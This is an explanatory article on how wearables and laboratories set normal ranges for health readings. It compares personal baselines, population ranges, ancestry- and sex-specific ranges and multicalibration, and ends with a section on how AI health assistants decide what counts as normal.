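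Someone who has just had an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. Someone with undiagnosed hypertension wants high sensitivity, and someone healthy wants few false alarms. The differences by age that Apple found favour the first user and disadvantage the other two. They leave young people with more missed cases and older people with more false alarms, which makes the chance that an alert is right more similar across ages, as the hypothetical showed.

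The FDA has approved a plan that lets Apple add demographic data to the model's inputs without a new application, provided tests show the new version is no worse than the first release. If Apple adds age, older users' scores will probably rise and younger users' scores will fall. An alert would then mean something more similar at 25 and at 70, but the watch would probably miss even more of the young people who have hypertension.

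## Does comparing people with their own past solve the problem?

Comparing people with their own past solves part of the problem. An app that compares wearers only with themselves, as Apple's Vitals and Google's personal range largely do, doesn't need them to resemble anybody else, and it can pick up changes that a population range would miss. But it can't show whether someone's usual level is healthy. It also gives many false alarms when it has few readings, and it adapts to slow changes that should cause concern.

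### How much one person varies

The case for personal baselines depends on how much one person's readings vary compared with the differences between people. Laboratory scientists express this as a ratio:

individuality index = variation within a person / variation between people

If the index is low, each person's readings stay in a narrow band within the wider population range, so a change that is large for that person can still fall inside that range. If the index is near 1, one person's readings vary about as much as people differ from each other, so a personal range adds little. A common rule of thumb from Harris and colleagues is that population ranges may not be good enough when the index is below 0.6.

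Resting pulse is well below that, with an index of about 0.39 in the Fitbit data from Quer and colleagues. This is the typical day-to-day standard deviation within a person, 3.03 beats per minute, divided by the standard deviation between people, 7.7. A typical man's own readings cover about 12 beats, while the range for 95% of men covers 30. A rise from 64 to 74 would be more than three of his own standard deviations, even though 74 is unremarkable in the population.

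Oura ring users show much the same pattern. Soltani, Viswanath and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Impact of Intensive, Longitudinal Sampling on Assessments of Statistical Power*, compared 16,010 people whose sleeping heart rate was recorded every night in May 2020. About 99% of them had readings that varied less than everyone's readings pooled together.

They also looked for a small, regular difference in heart rate between weekend and weekday nights. They needed a median of 428 pairs of nights to detect it when they compared randomly chosen people, but 12 when they compared each person's weekends with the same person's weekdays. The median of 12 leaves out about a third of the participants, in whom at least one of the study's three versions of this test never found a difference. Comparing people with themselves also showed that heart rate falls at weekends in a sizeable minority, although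 it rises by about one beat per minute on average.

### Blood counts over twenty years

Smartwatches are too new to show whether a person's usual level lasts for decades, but hospital records go back far enough. *Haematological setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype* (Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examined the complete blood count, a routine test that measures red cells, white cells and platelets. It covered more than 12,000 adults over 20 years, according to Harvard Medical School.

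For each measurement, the researchers estimated each person's set point, the value around which that person's results fluctuate. They fitted up to three bell curves to the person's results and took the centre of the largest, so that a few results from a passing infection had little influence. The differences between people's set points lasted at least 20 years. Together, the nine set points distinguished a typical healthy adult from 98% of other healthy adults.

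American Scientist illustrates these personal ranges, which are a third as wide as the population's, with white blood cell counts. The standard range is 4 to 11 billion per litre, but one person's own range might be 4.5 to 7 and another's 7.5 to 10. If the second person's count fell to 5, the laboratory would report it as normal, even though it was below that person's own range.

Such a fall can matter. *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype* (Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, compared people's white cell set points from 2002 to 2006 with their worst result in 2007. Deaths within a year were most common among people with a high set point and a low current count (6.9%), followed by people with a low set point and a high current count (4.5%).

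The study deliberately selected patients who were healthier than average. They needed at least five routine counts and no hospital stay longer than 48 hours, and those in the main groups had to be alive at the end of the study. The main groups therefore exclude people whose blood counts drifted because of a fatal illness, which probably makes set points look steadier than they are in the whole population.

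Personal ranges aren't always narrower than population ranges. *Utilizing the stability of individual homeostatic setpoints over time* (Aarsand, 2025) describes a study of 40 laboratory measurements in which about half the participants had a personal range wider than the population's for a few of the measurements. Those people would get false alarms from the standard range.

### Ranges that are too personal

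The largest test of personal ranges so far was much less favourable. Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers*, used nearly 2 billion laboratory results to compare three kinds of range for 30 common blood tests. These included the standard population range and a personal range, calculated by Foy and colleagues' method as the person's set point plus or minus two standard deviations.

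The third was a blend of the two, produced by a model called NORMA. NORMA is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it learned to predict a patient's next result from their earlier results, age and sex. During training it also received a label marking the next result as low, normal or high by population standards. To get a patient's range, the researchers set this label to normal and took the middle 95% of the predicted values.

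| Patients | Flagged by population range | Flagged by blend | Flagged by personal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients in Israel (1.45 million) | 29.6% | 39.1% | 46.8% |
| Intensive care patients in the United States (98,432) | 50.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% |
| Surgical patients in South Korea (51,159) | 35.1% | 42.5% | 57.0% |

In the Israeli data, flags from the personal range had almost no relation to who later died, after adjustment for age and sex. Flags from the blend had a strong relation for several tests. For example, people with a flagged haemoglobin result died at 3.7 times the rate of others.

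The blend's extra flags were also followed by illness or death more often than the personal range's. Of every 100 Israeli outpatients whose results fell within the standard range but were flagged by the blend, 30 died and 46 developed chronic kidney disease in up to ten years of follow-up. For the personal range, the figures were 24 and 39. About half of the results that the blend flagged were followed by one outside the standard range, typically 8.7 months later.

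Overall, though, the blend predicted deaths no better than the standard range. The average scores for the Israeli patients (0.5 is chance) were 0.752 for the blend, 0.758 for the standard range and 0.748 for the personal range. The scores are close partly because the predictions also used age and sex, which probably account for most of their accuracy. Shah and colleagues argue that the blend is useful mainly for people whose results fall within the standard range.

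Even there, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the personal range flagged 27 of every 100 results inside the standard range and the blend flagged only 12. A test that flags fewer results tends to have a higher share of correct alarms. Combining the flagging rates with the death rates gives, per 100 results, roughly six or seven deaths among the people flagged by the personal range and three or four among those flagged by the blend, so the personal range identified more of the people who died. A better comparison would widen the personal ranges until they also flagged 12 results per 100, and then count the deaths.

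### Why five results are not enough

Many of the false alarms probably come from short histories. The Israeli patients needed only five earlier results per test. Suppose a healthy person's results follow a bell curve, and their normal range is set at two standard deviations either side of their average. If the average and standard deviation are estimated from five results, the range leaves out about 14% of that person's future results, not 5%, because the estimated average is a little off and the estimated spread is often much too small by chance. With 28 results, the share falls to about 6%.

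An invented example from *Prediction interval* shows how badly a small sample can mislead. Four glucose results for one person are 4.20, 4.23, 4.15 and 4.25 mmol per litre. Their standard deviation is only 0.04, so a purely personal range would run from 4.12 to 4.29, and an entirely ordinary result of 4.4 would be abnormal. The article instead borrows the typical within-person variation from studies of other people, which is 5%, and gets a range of 3.75 to 4.67. Coskun (2024), in *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data*, gives the general formula:

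personal range = set point ± k × √((n + 1) / n) × √(within-person variance + measurement variance)

Here n is the number of earlier results. The first square root widens the range because the set point is uncertain. The factor k is 1.96 when there are more than 30 results and larger when there are fewer.

The two large blood studies may disagree because they set the within-person spread differently. Foy and colleagues used the average spread for everybody and found in 2023 that personal ranges predicted death better than standard ones for nearly every blood count measurement. Shah and colleagues used each patient's own spread. They also included tests such as sodium, potassium and calcium, which have individuality indices between about 0.7 and 1.2 and for which a personal range adds little.

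However, a borrowed spread is also based on a typical user. In the Fitbit data, day-to-day variation in pulse was larger in women of childbearing age than in men of the same age, larger in people with a body mass index over 30, and smallest in people over 60. Using the average spread would give a 70-year-old with a steady pulse too wide a range and a 32-year-old woman a slightly too narrow one.

### People the comparison left out

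The NORMA study didn't test personal ranges on the people who need them most. It excluded patients whose own average lay outside the population range, to avoid treating an existing illness as normal. All three methods also counted every result outside the population range as abnormal, so a personal range could add flags but not remove them. The trained runner with a resting pulse of 42 wants a personal range mainly to stop false alarms, and the study can't show how well a personal range would do that.

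A version of NORMA for pulse would probably serve such a runner badly. It would calculate its range by assuming that the next reading will be normal by population standards, so for someone whose healthy pulse is 42, the range would probably lie mostly above 42.

The study also included no wearable data. About 97% of the patients in the training data came from a single hospital system, and doctors had ordered the tests, often for people who were already ill. Watches give a reading every night, which largely removes the problem of short histories. But most wearers are healthier than these patients, so a larger share of flags would be false alarms, for the same reason that a blood pressure alert is less reliable at 25 than at 70.

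The Fitbit data give some idea of how many alarms a personal rule would produce. Quer and colleagues counted episodes in which a person's pulse was more than two standard deviations above the average of their previous 20 readings, for at least three readings in a row within five days. The median was three episodes in up to two years, which most people could tolerate. Chance alone would rarely produce three such readings in a row, so most episodes probably had a cause, such as an infection or several late nights, but Quer and colleagues could not check this.

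Doctors can act on a blood test more directly than on an overnight pulse reading, but Aarsand says there is no evidence yet that personal ranges make people healthier, even for blood tests.

### Mixing a person with the population

An app doesn't need a neural network to blend personal and population data. Statisticians have long used a simple formula, the shrinkage estimator, which pulls a person's average toward the population's. It works much like the shrinkage in fitness estimates, but here the pull weakens as readings accumulate:

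estimate = w × own average + (1 − w) × population average

w = B / (B + W / n)

B is the variance between people, W is the variance within a person and n is the number of nights. The weight w on the person's own data rises with n and starts higher if people differ a lot from each other.

For resting pulse, B is 7.7², or 59.3, and W is 3.03², or 9.2. If the runner's new watch records 42 on the first night, the weight on that reading is 59.3 / (59.3 + 9.2) = 0.87, so the estimate is 0.87 × 42 + 0.13 × 65.5, which is about 45. If the average after seven nights is still 42, the weight is 59.3 / (59.3 + 1.3) = 0.98 and the estimate is 42.5, so the population average has almost no influence after a week.

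The learning period lasts longer for readings that are less individual. With an individuality index of 1, about that of sodium or potassium, the weight on the person's own data is 0.5 after one reading and 0.88 after seven. An app that used the same learning period for every measurement would therefore rely on personal data too early for some and too late for others.

The formula also assumes that nights are independent. If a new owner has flu in the first week, the seven high readings share one cause and carry much less information than seven independent readings, but the estimate would still give them a weight of 98%.

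Shah and colleagues object to this kind of blend because the population's influence fades as data accumulate. They argue that the range then becomes purely personal, with the same excess alarms and the same risk of treating a disease as normal. NORMA's ranges stop narrowing after about 30 results because the model assumes a normal state at every prediction.

The objection is right about disease. If someone's pulse has been 90 for years because of an untreated thyroid problem, the formula gives 89.5 after seven nights, which is an accurate estimate of their usual pulse but not a healthy one. The objection is weaker on false alarms, at least for watches. A range from a month of nightly readings is far more reliable than one from five blood tests, so ending up with a purely personal range does less harm.

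### People who were ill from the start

A personal baseline misleads people most when their illness began before they bought the device. In *Resting Heart Rate and Associations With Clinical Measures*, Feng, Short and colleagues (2024) measured the resting pulse of 875 American adults with a research watch. People with a higher pulse were more likely to have type 2 diabetes and tended to have a higher body mass index, more signs of inflammation in the blood and more disability. A person with diabetes and a steady pulse of 85 would see only typical readings in an app that compared them with their own past.

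A stable blood count inside the normal range can also be a sign of higher risk. American Scientist reports that patients with high white cell set points were nearly twice as likely to die as similar patients with low ones, and more likely to develop type 2 diabetes. A method that looks only for change from a person's usual level will miss that risk.

Some developers count this adaptation as an advantage. *AI on the Pulse* (2025), which presents a home monitoring system, describes a patient whose blood pressure was stable but always in the abnormal zone. The article calls this the patient's "personal normality", and the model adapts to it so that sudden changes stand out. This helps a nurse who already knows the patient has high blood pressure. It could be dangerous for someone without a diagnosis, because constant high pressure damages the arteries even if it is usual for that person.

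Coskun suggests using a population range as a guard against extreme personal ranges, since an undetected illness can shift a person's level. The population range would catch the pulse of 90 if its upper limit were 80 or 85. But it would also flag the runner at 42 and the lung patient whose usual oxygen level is 90%, which is the problem personal baselines were supposed to solve. An app can't tell from the readings alone whether an unusual level comes from training, a known illness or an unknown one. It needs other information, such as a diagnosis or the user's own answer.

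### People with too few readings

A baseline also needs regular wear. *AskWearables* (2026) describes software that prepares wearable data for AI assistants. It defines a personal baseline as the median and middle half of the values from the last 28 valid days, and requires at least 14 valid days. For heart rate, a day is valid only if the device recorded about ten hours or more. In the Stanford heart study, participants who shared data contributed a median of eight days, so most would not have got a baseline.

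Other people lose their baseline when they change device, because the software restarts it. Restarting is sensible, since two devices can differ by several beats per minute on the same wrist, but it leaves the user with no baseline for at least two weeks. Laboratories have a similar problem when they change their methods, and Aarsand lists it among the obstacles to personal ranges.

The readings must also come from a settled period. *Monitoring Training Adaptation and Recovery Status in Athletes Using Heart Rate Variability* advises athletes to measure on at least seven consecutive days of typical training, because heavy training makes the readings vary more. People with an illness that flares up every few weeks may never have a settled fortnight. Their personal range would either be so wide that it flagged almost nothing or depend on whether they started during a good spell.

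### Bodies that keep changing

Laboratory scientists avoid personal ranges for measurements that follow a rhythm or a trend, because a single range can't describe a level that keeps changing. Most wearable readings follow both. In the Fitbit data, average pulse was two beats per minute higher in early January than in late July. Skin temperature rises after ovulation, so a baseline taken over three nights before ovulation would make a healthy second half of the menstrual cycle look like a fever.

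Pregnancy is the clearest case of steady change. Bruce, González and colleagues (2024), in *Biometrics of complete human pregnancy recorded by wearable devices*, followed 97 full-term pregnancies in Oura users. The median nightly maximum heart rate was 66.9 beats per minute before pregnancy, 75.3 in the third trimester and 66.1 after the birth. In a much smaller study, *Continuous 7-Month Internet of Things–Based Monitoring of Health Parameters*, resting heart rate rose from 60 in week 13 to 70 in week 32, stayed there until the birth and was back to its early level four weeks after the birth.

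An app with a 28-day moving baseline would show almost none of this. A rise of 10 beats over 19 weeks is about half a beat a week, and the baseline reflects the pulse about two weeks earlier, so each reading would be only about one beat above it. After the birth, the pulse falls by 2.5 beats a week, so readings would be about five beats below the baseline. The app would treat the recovery as more unusual than the rise. A baseline fixed before pregnancy would have the opposite problem and flag nearly every night of the last two months.

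A pregnant user needs a comparison with the expected course of pregnancy. Bruce and colleagues expressed each reading as a distance from the person's own level before pregnancy, then looked at how this distance typically changed week by week. In 23 pregnancies that ended early, skin temperature departed from the typical pattern around the time of the loss. This method combines a personal baseline with population data, so it depends on whose pregnancies the typical pattern is based on, and all these users had bought the ring themselves. Researchers at Oura have since analysed a larger set of 10,318 pregnancies (Adaimi, Thigpen and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Trajectories in Sleep, Temperature Trends, Cardiorespiratory, and Activity Metrics*), which makes it more feasible to calculate typical patterns for smaller groups.

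Ageing and loss of fitness are slower still. If someone's resting pulse climbs from 60 to 70 beats per minute over five years, it rises by a sixth of a beat per minute each month, which a monthly baseline will not flag. Yet Quer and colleagues cite a large study that linked a rise in resting pulse over two to ten years to a higher risk of diabetes. Only a comparison with a much older baseline would reveal the change, so an app that discards old data can't detect it.

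When a new medicine suddenly changes someone's readings, their baseline is confusing for weeks. Suppose a beta blocker lowers a person's pulse from 75 to 60 overnight, and the app sets the normal range as the middle half of readings from the last 28 nights. For the first week, every reading is far below the range. From about the eighth night to the twenty-first, the range runs from 60 to 75, and the app would miss most real changes within it. After that, the app treats 60 as typical. If the patient then forgets the tablets and the pulse returns to 75, the app flags a level that was normal a month before, and it cannot explain why without a record of the medicine.

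## Should normal ranges be split by sex, age, ancestry or body size?

Whether to split a normal range depends on why a group's readings differ. A separate range helps if the reason is harmless, but it does harm if the readings differ because more of the group's members are ill or have lived in bad conditions. App makers have three options: one range for everybody, a range for each group, or a model that uses the cause of the difference, such as a gene or a medicine. Personal ranges don't remove the need to choose, because they can't show whether someone's usual level is healthy. Researchers have studied these options mostly in hospitals, and most of the evidence comes from four medical tests.

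### One person, many groups

A heavy woman can be fitter than other women of her weight but less fit than most women of her age. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group to compare her with the reference class problem. *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree* traces it to the logician John Venn, who observed that everything has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it arises in several theories of probability, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency.

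*Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction* quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's advice to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". For a man of 21 with tuberculosis, that means other people of 21 with tuberculosis. But statistics for two equally narrow classes can conflict. In an example from *Objective consequentialism and the plurality of chances*, one drug works better among educated white women in Boston and another among educated white women under 40. If nobody has data on women in both groups, the advice doesn't settle which drug is better for them.

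Narrow classes also leave too few people in each group. Two sexes, seven age bands, five ancestries and four classes of body mass index make 280 groups, and every further yes-or-no trait doubles that number. A complete set of ranges would need 33,600 healthy volunteers, spread evenly, to reach the usual minimum of 120 per group. The 22,379 tests behind the American fitness standards would average 80 per group, with far fewer in the rare ones.

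### Kidneys: taking race out of the formula

Doctors use a blood test, age and sex to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). Older formulas also included race, and the 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. In the United States, patients with kidney disease can start to collect waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls below 20. A Black patient's result of 18 became 21, so the patient could not start collecting time until the disease got worse.

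Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. Participants reached the threshold of 20 sooner when their kidney function was estimated without the race term. But the common estimates matched directly measured kidney function poorly, so removing the term left a lot of other error.

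*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that a task force of two American kidney organisations weighed 26 approaches over ten months and recommended a formula without race. In 2022, the American transplant network required this formula for new registrations (*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*). Transplant centres also had to adjust the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 109 of 274 eligible patients at one centre gained waiting time, 2.7 years on average and up to 21 years. Another 104 gained none because the centre lacked the laboratory records it needed, and nine had died.

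A drawback of the change is that doctors also use eGFR to choose drug doses, so an estimate that is too low can lead to too small a dose. But with the old formula, hospitals had no standard way to decide whether the race term applied to a multiracial patient.

### Lungs: an average of the old ranges

Lung tests compare the amount of air a person can blow out with the amount expected for their age, sex and height. Until recently, the expected amount also depended on race and was lower for Black people. In 2023, the American Thoracic Society advised laboratories to replace race-specific equations with one called GLI Global. According to *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024*, GLI Global is a weighted average of the older race-specific equations, so it is "race-neutral" only in the sense that nobody has to enter a race.

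The switch moved many people to a different category. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, 22.8% of Black patients had a more severe result under the new equation and 0.3% a milder one. Among White patients, 19.3% had a milder result and 0.2% a more severe one.

*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* compared the new labels with how patients' lung function later changed. Black patients whose results went from normal to abnormal under the race-neutral equation had a similar course to Black patients whose results were abnormal under both equations. White patients whose results went from abnormal to normal had a similar course to those whose results were normal under both. This is good evidence for the new labels, although it comes from a single centre.

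A more severe label can bring specialist care and more frequent checks, but it can also affect whether someone may have an operation, hold certain jobs or get insurance. Race was also a poor input in practice, since technicians sometimes guessed it in the hospital described in *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*.

### Weight: a lower limit for higher risk

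Experts have moved toward splitting body mass index ranges by ancestry. *Update on Obesity and Its Relationship to Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reports that the World Health Organization suggests limits of 23 for increased risk and 27.5 for high risk in Asian people, compared with the usual 25 and 30.

In *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk* (2021), Caleyachetty, Barber and colleagues used health records in England to find the BMI at which each group develops type 2 diabetes as often as White people with a BMI of 30. It was 23.9 for South Asian, 26.6 for Arab, 26.9 for Chinese and 28.1 for Black people. At a height of 1.70 metres, a South Asian person reaches that risk at about 69 kg and a White person at about 87 kg. An app that uses a limit of 30 for both warns the South Asian person about 18 kg too late.

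Ancestry is still a crude label. *Body Mass Index and Waist Circumference Cut-Points in Multi-Ethnic Populations* matched groups on fasting blood sugar and found that the equivalent of a body mass index of 30 was 25 for South Asian migrants in the UK and 18 for people living in India. An index of 18 counts as underweight, so it would not be a sensible limit for obesity. The researchers recommend 25 for South Asian people. The gap between the UK and Indian figures suggests that diet, living conditions or differences between the studies account for part of the apparent effect of ancestry.

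### White blood cells: a gene instead of a race

Neutrophils are white blood cells that fight bacteria, and doctors usually investigate a count below 1.5 billion per litre. Many healthy people always have counts near or below that limit because their red blood cells lack a protein called the Duffy antigen. According to *Frequency of benign neutropenia among Black versus White individuals*, 60 to 65% of African Americans have this blood type, called Duffy-null. People with it don't get more infections than other people.

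*The Duffy-null genotype and risk of infection* shows that the gene accounts for the difference. Among Black participants in UK Biobank, a large British research database, the count averaged 2.82 in people with the Duffy-null genotype and 4.43 in those without it. The genotype lowered the count by about the same amount in people of other ethnicities.

Using a single limit for everyone harms people with the Duffy-null genotype. *Systematic Duffy phenotyping reveals high prevalence of Duffy-null genotype among neutropenic patients* cites a study in which 63% of African American patients given a bone marrow biopsy only for a low neutrophil count were Duffy-null. A biopsy is painful and costs about $6,000 at one medical centre. Common entry limits for cancer trials would also exclude 20 to 30% of Duffy-null people. *Establishing Reference Intervals for White Blood Cell and Absolute Neutrophil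 Counts* proposes a separate range for them, with a lower limit of 1.01.

A separate range for Black patients would be a worse solution. *Incidence of Typical Neutrophil Count With Fy(a-b-) Status Among Hematology Referrals* covers 78 people with low neutrophil counts whom doctors at one hospital had referred to specialists. The harmless Duffy-null pattern explained the count in 41 of 53 Black patients and 9 of 25 others. A rule based on race would have been wrong for 21 of the 78, including 12 Black patients without the pattern whom it would have falsely reassured. Birthplace works no better for the children of migrants, since 11.2% of the Duffy-null patients in the Spanish study were born in Spain.

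This matters for apps that accept blood test results, as Apple's redesigned Health app will. If the app colours a neutrophil count of 1.3 red, a Duffy-null user sees a warning about a healthy count. One blood test could show whether a user is Duffy-null, and the result would hold for life.

### Harmless difference or recorded harm

The best argument for splitting is that a single range describes whoever supplied most of the data. For everyone else, the mismatch can lead to unnecessary biopsies in the case of neutrophils and missed deficiencies in the case of vitamin B12.

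The best argument against splitting is that a group's range reflects any harm the group has suffered. Suppose polluted air has reduced a group's average lung capacity by 0.3 litres without making most members obviously ill. A range based on the healthy-looking members will be about 0.3 litres lower than it would have been in clean air. An otherwise average member who has lost 0.3 litres will then get an average result, which hides the damage. *Strategies for the Management of a Pulmonary Function Laboratory* similarly objects that race-specific equations may perpetuate long-standing inequities.

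Whether to split a range depends mostly on what happens to people's health later. Duffy-null people with low counts stay as healthy as others, so a lower limit suits them. Black patients whom the lung equations moved to "abnormal" got worse much as other abnormal patients did, so they should not have had a lower limit. South Asian people develop diabetes at a lower weight, so they need a stricter limit, which a range made from their own middle 95% would not necessarily provide. Some cases will be mixed. Ancestry does contribute to lung size, and a group can have both smaller healthy lungs and more lung disease.

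The same test applies to age and body size. With a separate range for each age, high blood pressure would count as normal in old people because so many of them have it. American doctors use one threshold for adults of all ages because high pressure damages the arteries at any age. Similarly, comparing a heavy person's fitness only with other heavy people's may encourage them, but it can hide low fitness that matters for their health.

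### Male or female

Most apps ask for the user's sex, which matters far more for some readings than for others. It hardly changes the usual range for resting pulse, but it can move a cardio fitness label by two levels.

In a fitness formula, sex stands in for several physical differences, including heart size, muscle and haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Raising testosterone increases haemoglobin and muscle and lowering it reduces both, but hormone treatment barely changes an adult's height. A trans woman who has taken hormones for two years may therefore match neither the male standard nor the female one. If she is 45 and has a VO2max of 36, Google will rate her average if she selected male and very good if she selected female. There are no published fitness standards for trans people to show which rating is closer.

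Intersex people, whose bodies don't fit the usual definitions of male or female, have the same problem. Apple's Health records allow "female", "male", "other" or "not set", but the FRIEND standards have columns only for female and male, so an app has to pick one for users in the last two groups or show them no class. Leaving the sex field blank can also exclude users from the data used to build the next set of ranges, as it did in the Fitbit study.

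Ranges split by sex still give pregnant users the wrong comparison. Pregnancy raises resting pulse, which can take a healthy woman above the range for women, and her VO2max falls as she gains weight because it is measured per kilogram. A 65 kg woman with a VO2max of 32 mL/kg/min uses at most 2,080 mL of oxygen a minute. If she gains 12 kg and that maximum stays the same, her VO2max drops to 27, a larger fall than a decade of ageing usually brings. The week of pregnancy would be a far better input than sex for both readings.

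For each reading, an app maker could ask directly about the trait that sex stands in for. A cycle tracker, for example, needs to know whether the user has periods, which many trans men do and many women do not. Such questions are more intrusive than a single question about sex, and some users will reasonably refuse to answer them.

### Correct in every group at once

Splitting forces a maker to choose one group for each user. Multicalibration avoids the choice by requiring a model's predictions to be right on average for many overlapping groups at once. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that making many predictions at once eases the problem of choosing a group, known as the reference class problem. Nobody can check whether one person's risk was really 20%, but a maker can compare predicted risks with the average outcome in any sizeable group.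 The method therefore suits risks, such as the chance of high blood pressure, and can't directly determine whether a pulse of 42 is normal.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced the idea. They start from a list of groups, which may be very long and can include any group that a simple calculation on the data would pick out, such as women over 60 who take a beta blocker. For every group S on the list and every predicted risk v, the model must satisfy

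|v − share of the members of S with prediction v who have the condition| ≤ α

where α is the largest error the maker will accept. The algorithm starts with any model and looks for a group and a predicted risk where the error is larger than α. It moves those people's predictions to the true rate and searches again, until it finds no such error.

Suppose an app gives 1,000 people a risk of 20%, and the list of groups contains everyone, people over 70 and people with obesity. The maker accepts errors of up to 2 percentage points.

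| | People | True risk | Start | After correcting for age | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 600 | 15% | 20% | 20% | 15.7% |
| Over 70 only | 200 | 25% | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Obesity only | 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 100 | 40% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The true risk averages 30% among people over 70 and 30% among people with obesity. Correcting each group separately would give 30% to anyone in either group, which is 10 points too low for people in both and 10 points too high for people with obesity only. The algorithm first raises the estimate for everyone over 70 to 30%. It then finds that people with obesity whose estimate is 30% have a true risk of 40%, and raises their estimate. After three more corrections, every group's estimate is within 2 points of its true risk. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the same reason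 for rejecting separate corrections, and adds that there may be too many groups to list.

When base rates differ between groups, a model's risk scores can't have both equal error rates and the same meaning in every group. Multicalibration keeps the meaning the same. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this choice with the example of Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease that is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. They argue that a genomics company should not lower this group's predicted risk to equalise false alarms, but should look for differences within the group instead of giving all its members the same figure.

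### The price in data

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration (2026)* proves how much data multicalibration needs. For ordinary calibration, the number of people needed grows with 1/error², so halving the error takes four times as many. For multicalibration over a list of groups that lengthens as the accepted error shrinks, it grows with 1/error³, so halving the error takes eight times as many. With a short, fixed list, the number grows at the same rate as for ordinary calibration, but the starting number can be high because ten overlapping groups can form up to 1,024 combinations.

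The original multicalibration guarantee covers only groups above a minimum share of the population, and lowering that minimum requires more data. Okoroafor proves that, for some very large collections of groups, measuring how far someone else's finished model is from multicalibration takes more computation than training a multicalibrated one. A regulator checking a short list of named groups would not have this difficulty.

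An app may not know which groups its users belong to. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups (2025)* uses a second model to guess the missing labels. Correcting the predictions for the guessed groups provably lowers the upper bound on error in the true groups. Users who chose not to state their ancestry might not want an app to guess it.

### Tests on health data

In the largest test, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) applied two established calculators, one for heart disease and one for bone fractures, each to over a million patients. *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* reports that both were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for many groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity, income level and immigration history. Adjusting the calculators with an adapted algorithm reduced the variance of the groups' errors by 98.8% for heart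 disease and 94.3% for fractures. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* notes that every group had at least 5,000 people and that all the patients came from Clalit, an Israeli health care provider.

Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, tested a weaker requirement, that predictions be right only on average in each group. When they applied the corrected models to patients from other places, times or migration backgrounds, the groups' average error was still about 72% smaller than without the correction. This is encouraging for consumer apps, whose users usually differ from the people in the original study.

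Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, predicted which emergency patients two Boston hospitals would admit. Correcting for combinations of race, ethnicity and gender reduced the average calibration error of these groups from 0.083 to 0.065 at one hospital and from 0.111 to 0.080 at the other. Correcting for each trait separately reduced it only to 0.074 and 0.086. Overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers left out groups smaller than 0.1% of patients. The records listed gender only as women or men, so the study can't show whether the method helps trans or intersex patients.

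Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, found much less benefit. One of their datasets was MEPS, an American health survey. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration (2026)* describes a version with 11,079 records and 14 groups, used to predict who will use a lot of health care. An uncorrected neural network had an error of 0.086 in its worst group. One multicalibration algorithm reduced this to 0.076 and another raised it to 0.104, and neither produced a statistically significant improvement. The second also lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. For a badly calibrated model, multicalibration reduced the worst-group error from 0.287 to 0.104, but a standard correction that ignores groups reduced it to 0.122.

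The studies' results probably differ because of their starting points. Hansen and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same kind of people. Barda and colleagues started with calculators developed elsewhere, which had more to correct, and had about a hundred times as much data. An app that applies an imported formula to its users resembles the second case. If its maker lacks data on individuals, published rates may be enough. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* describes using the algorithm to match a model to reported death rates by age and sex. The researchers had planned to add existing illnesses but judged the published figures too unreliable.

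Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address unfair data. If people in poor areas see doctors less often, fewer of those with diabetes are diagnosed. A model multicalibrated on diagnoses will correctly predict how many people in these areas are diagnosed but underestimate how many have diabetes.

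## What do AI health assistants say to users with unusual readings?

An AI health assistant answers in sentences where an older app would show a label. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write fluent answers. When a user asks something like "is my heart all right?", the assistant draws on their watch data, laboratory results and messages. To call a reading good or bad, it still needs a standard for what is normal, which it can take from its training text, look up in a table or on the web, or calculate from the user's own past data. The user may not be able to tell which of these it did.

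### From a question to a verdict

*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, a research prototype built at Google. One part turns the user's question into a plan for analysing their Fitbit data, then writes and runs the code. It has a table of percentiles for each age band and gender, so it can compare the user with their peers. A second part looks up medical facts and population statistics, and a third acts as a coach.

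The plan depends on choices that suit most people. For the question "Am I getting more fit?", the researchers give average daily steps and resting pulse as examples of suitable measures. As with health age scores, a lower pulse caused by a beta blocker could be mistaken for better fitness, and a wheelchair user might have no steps to count.

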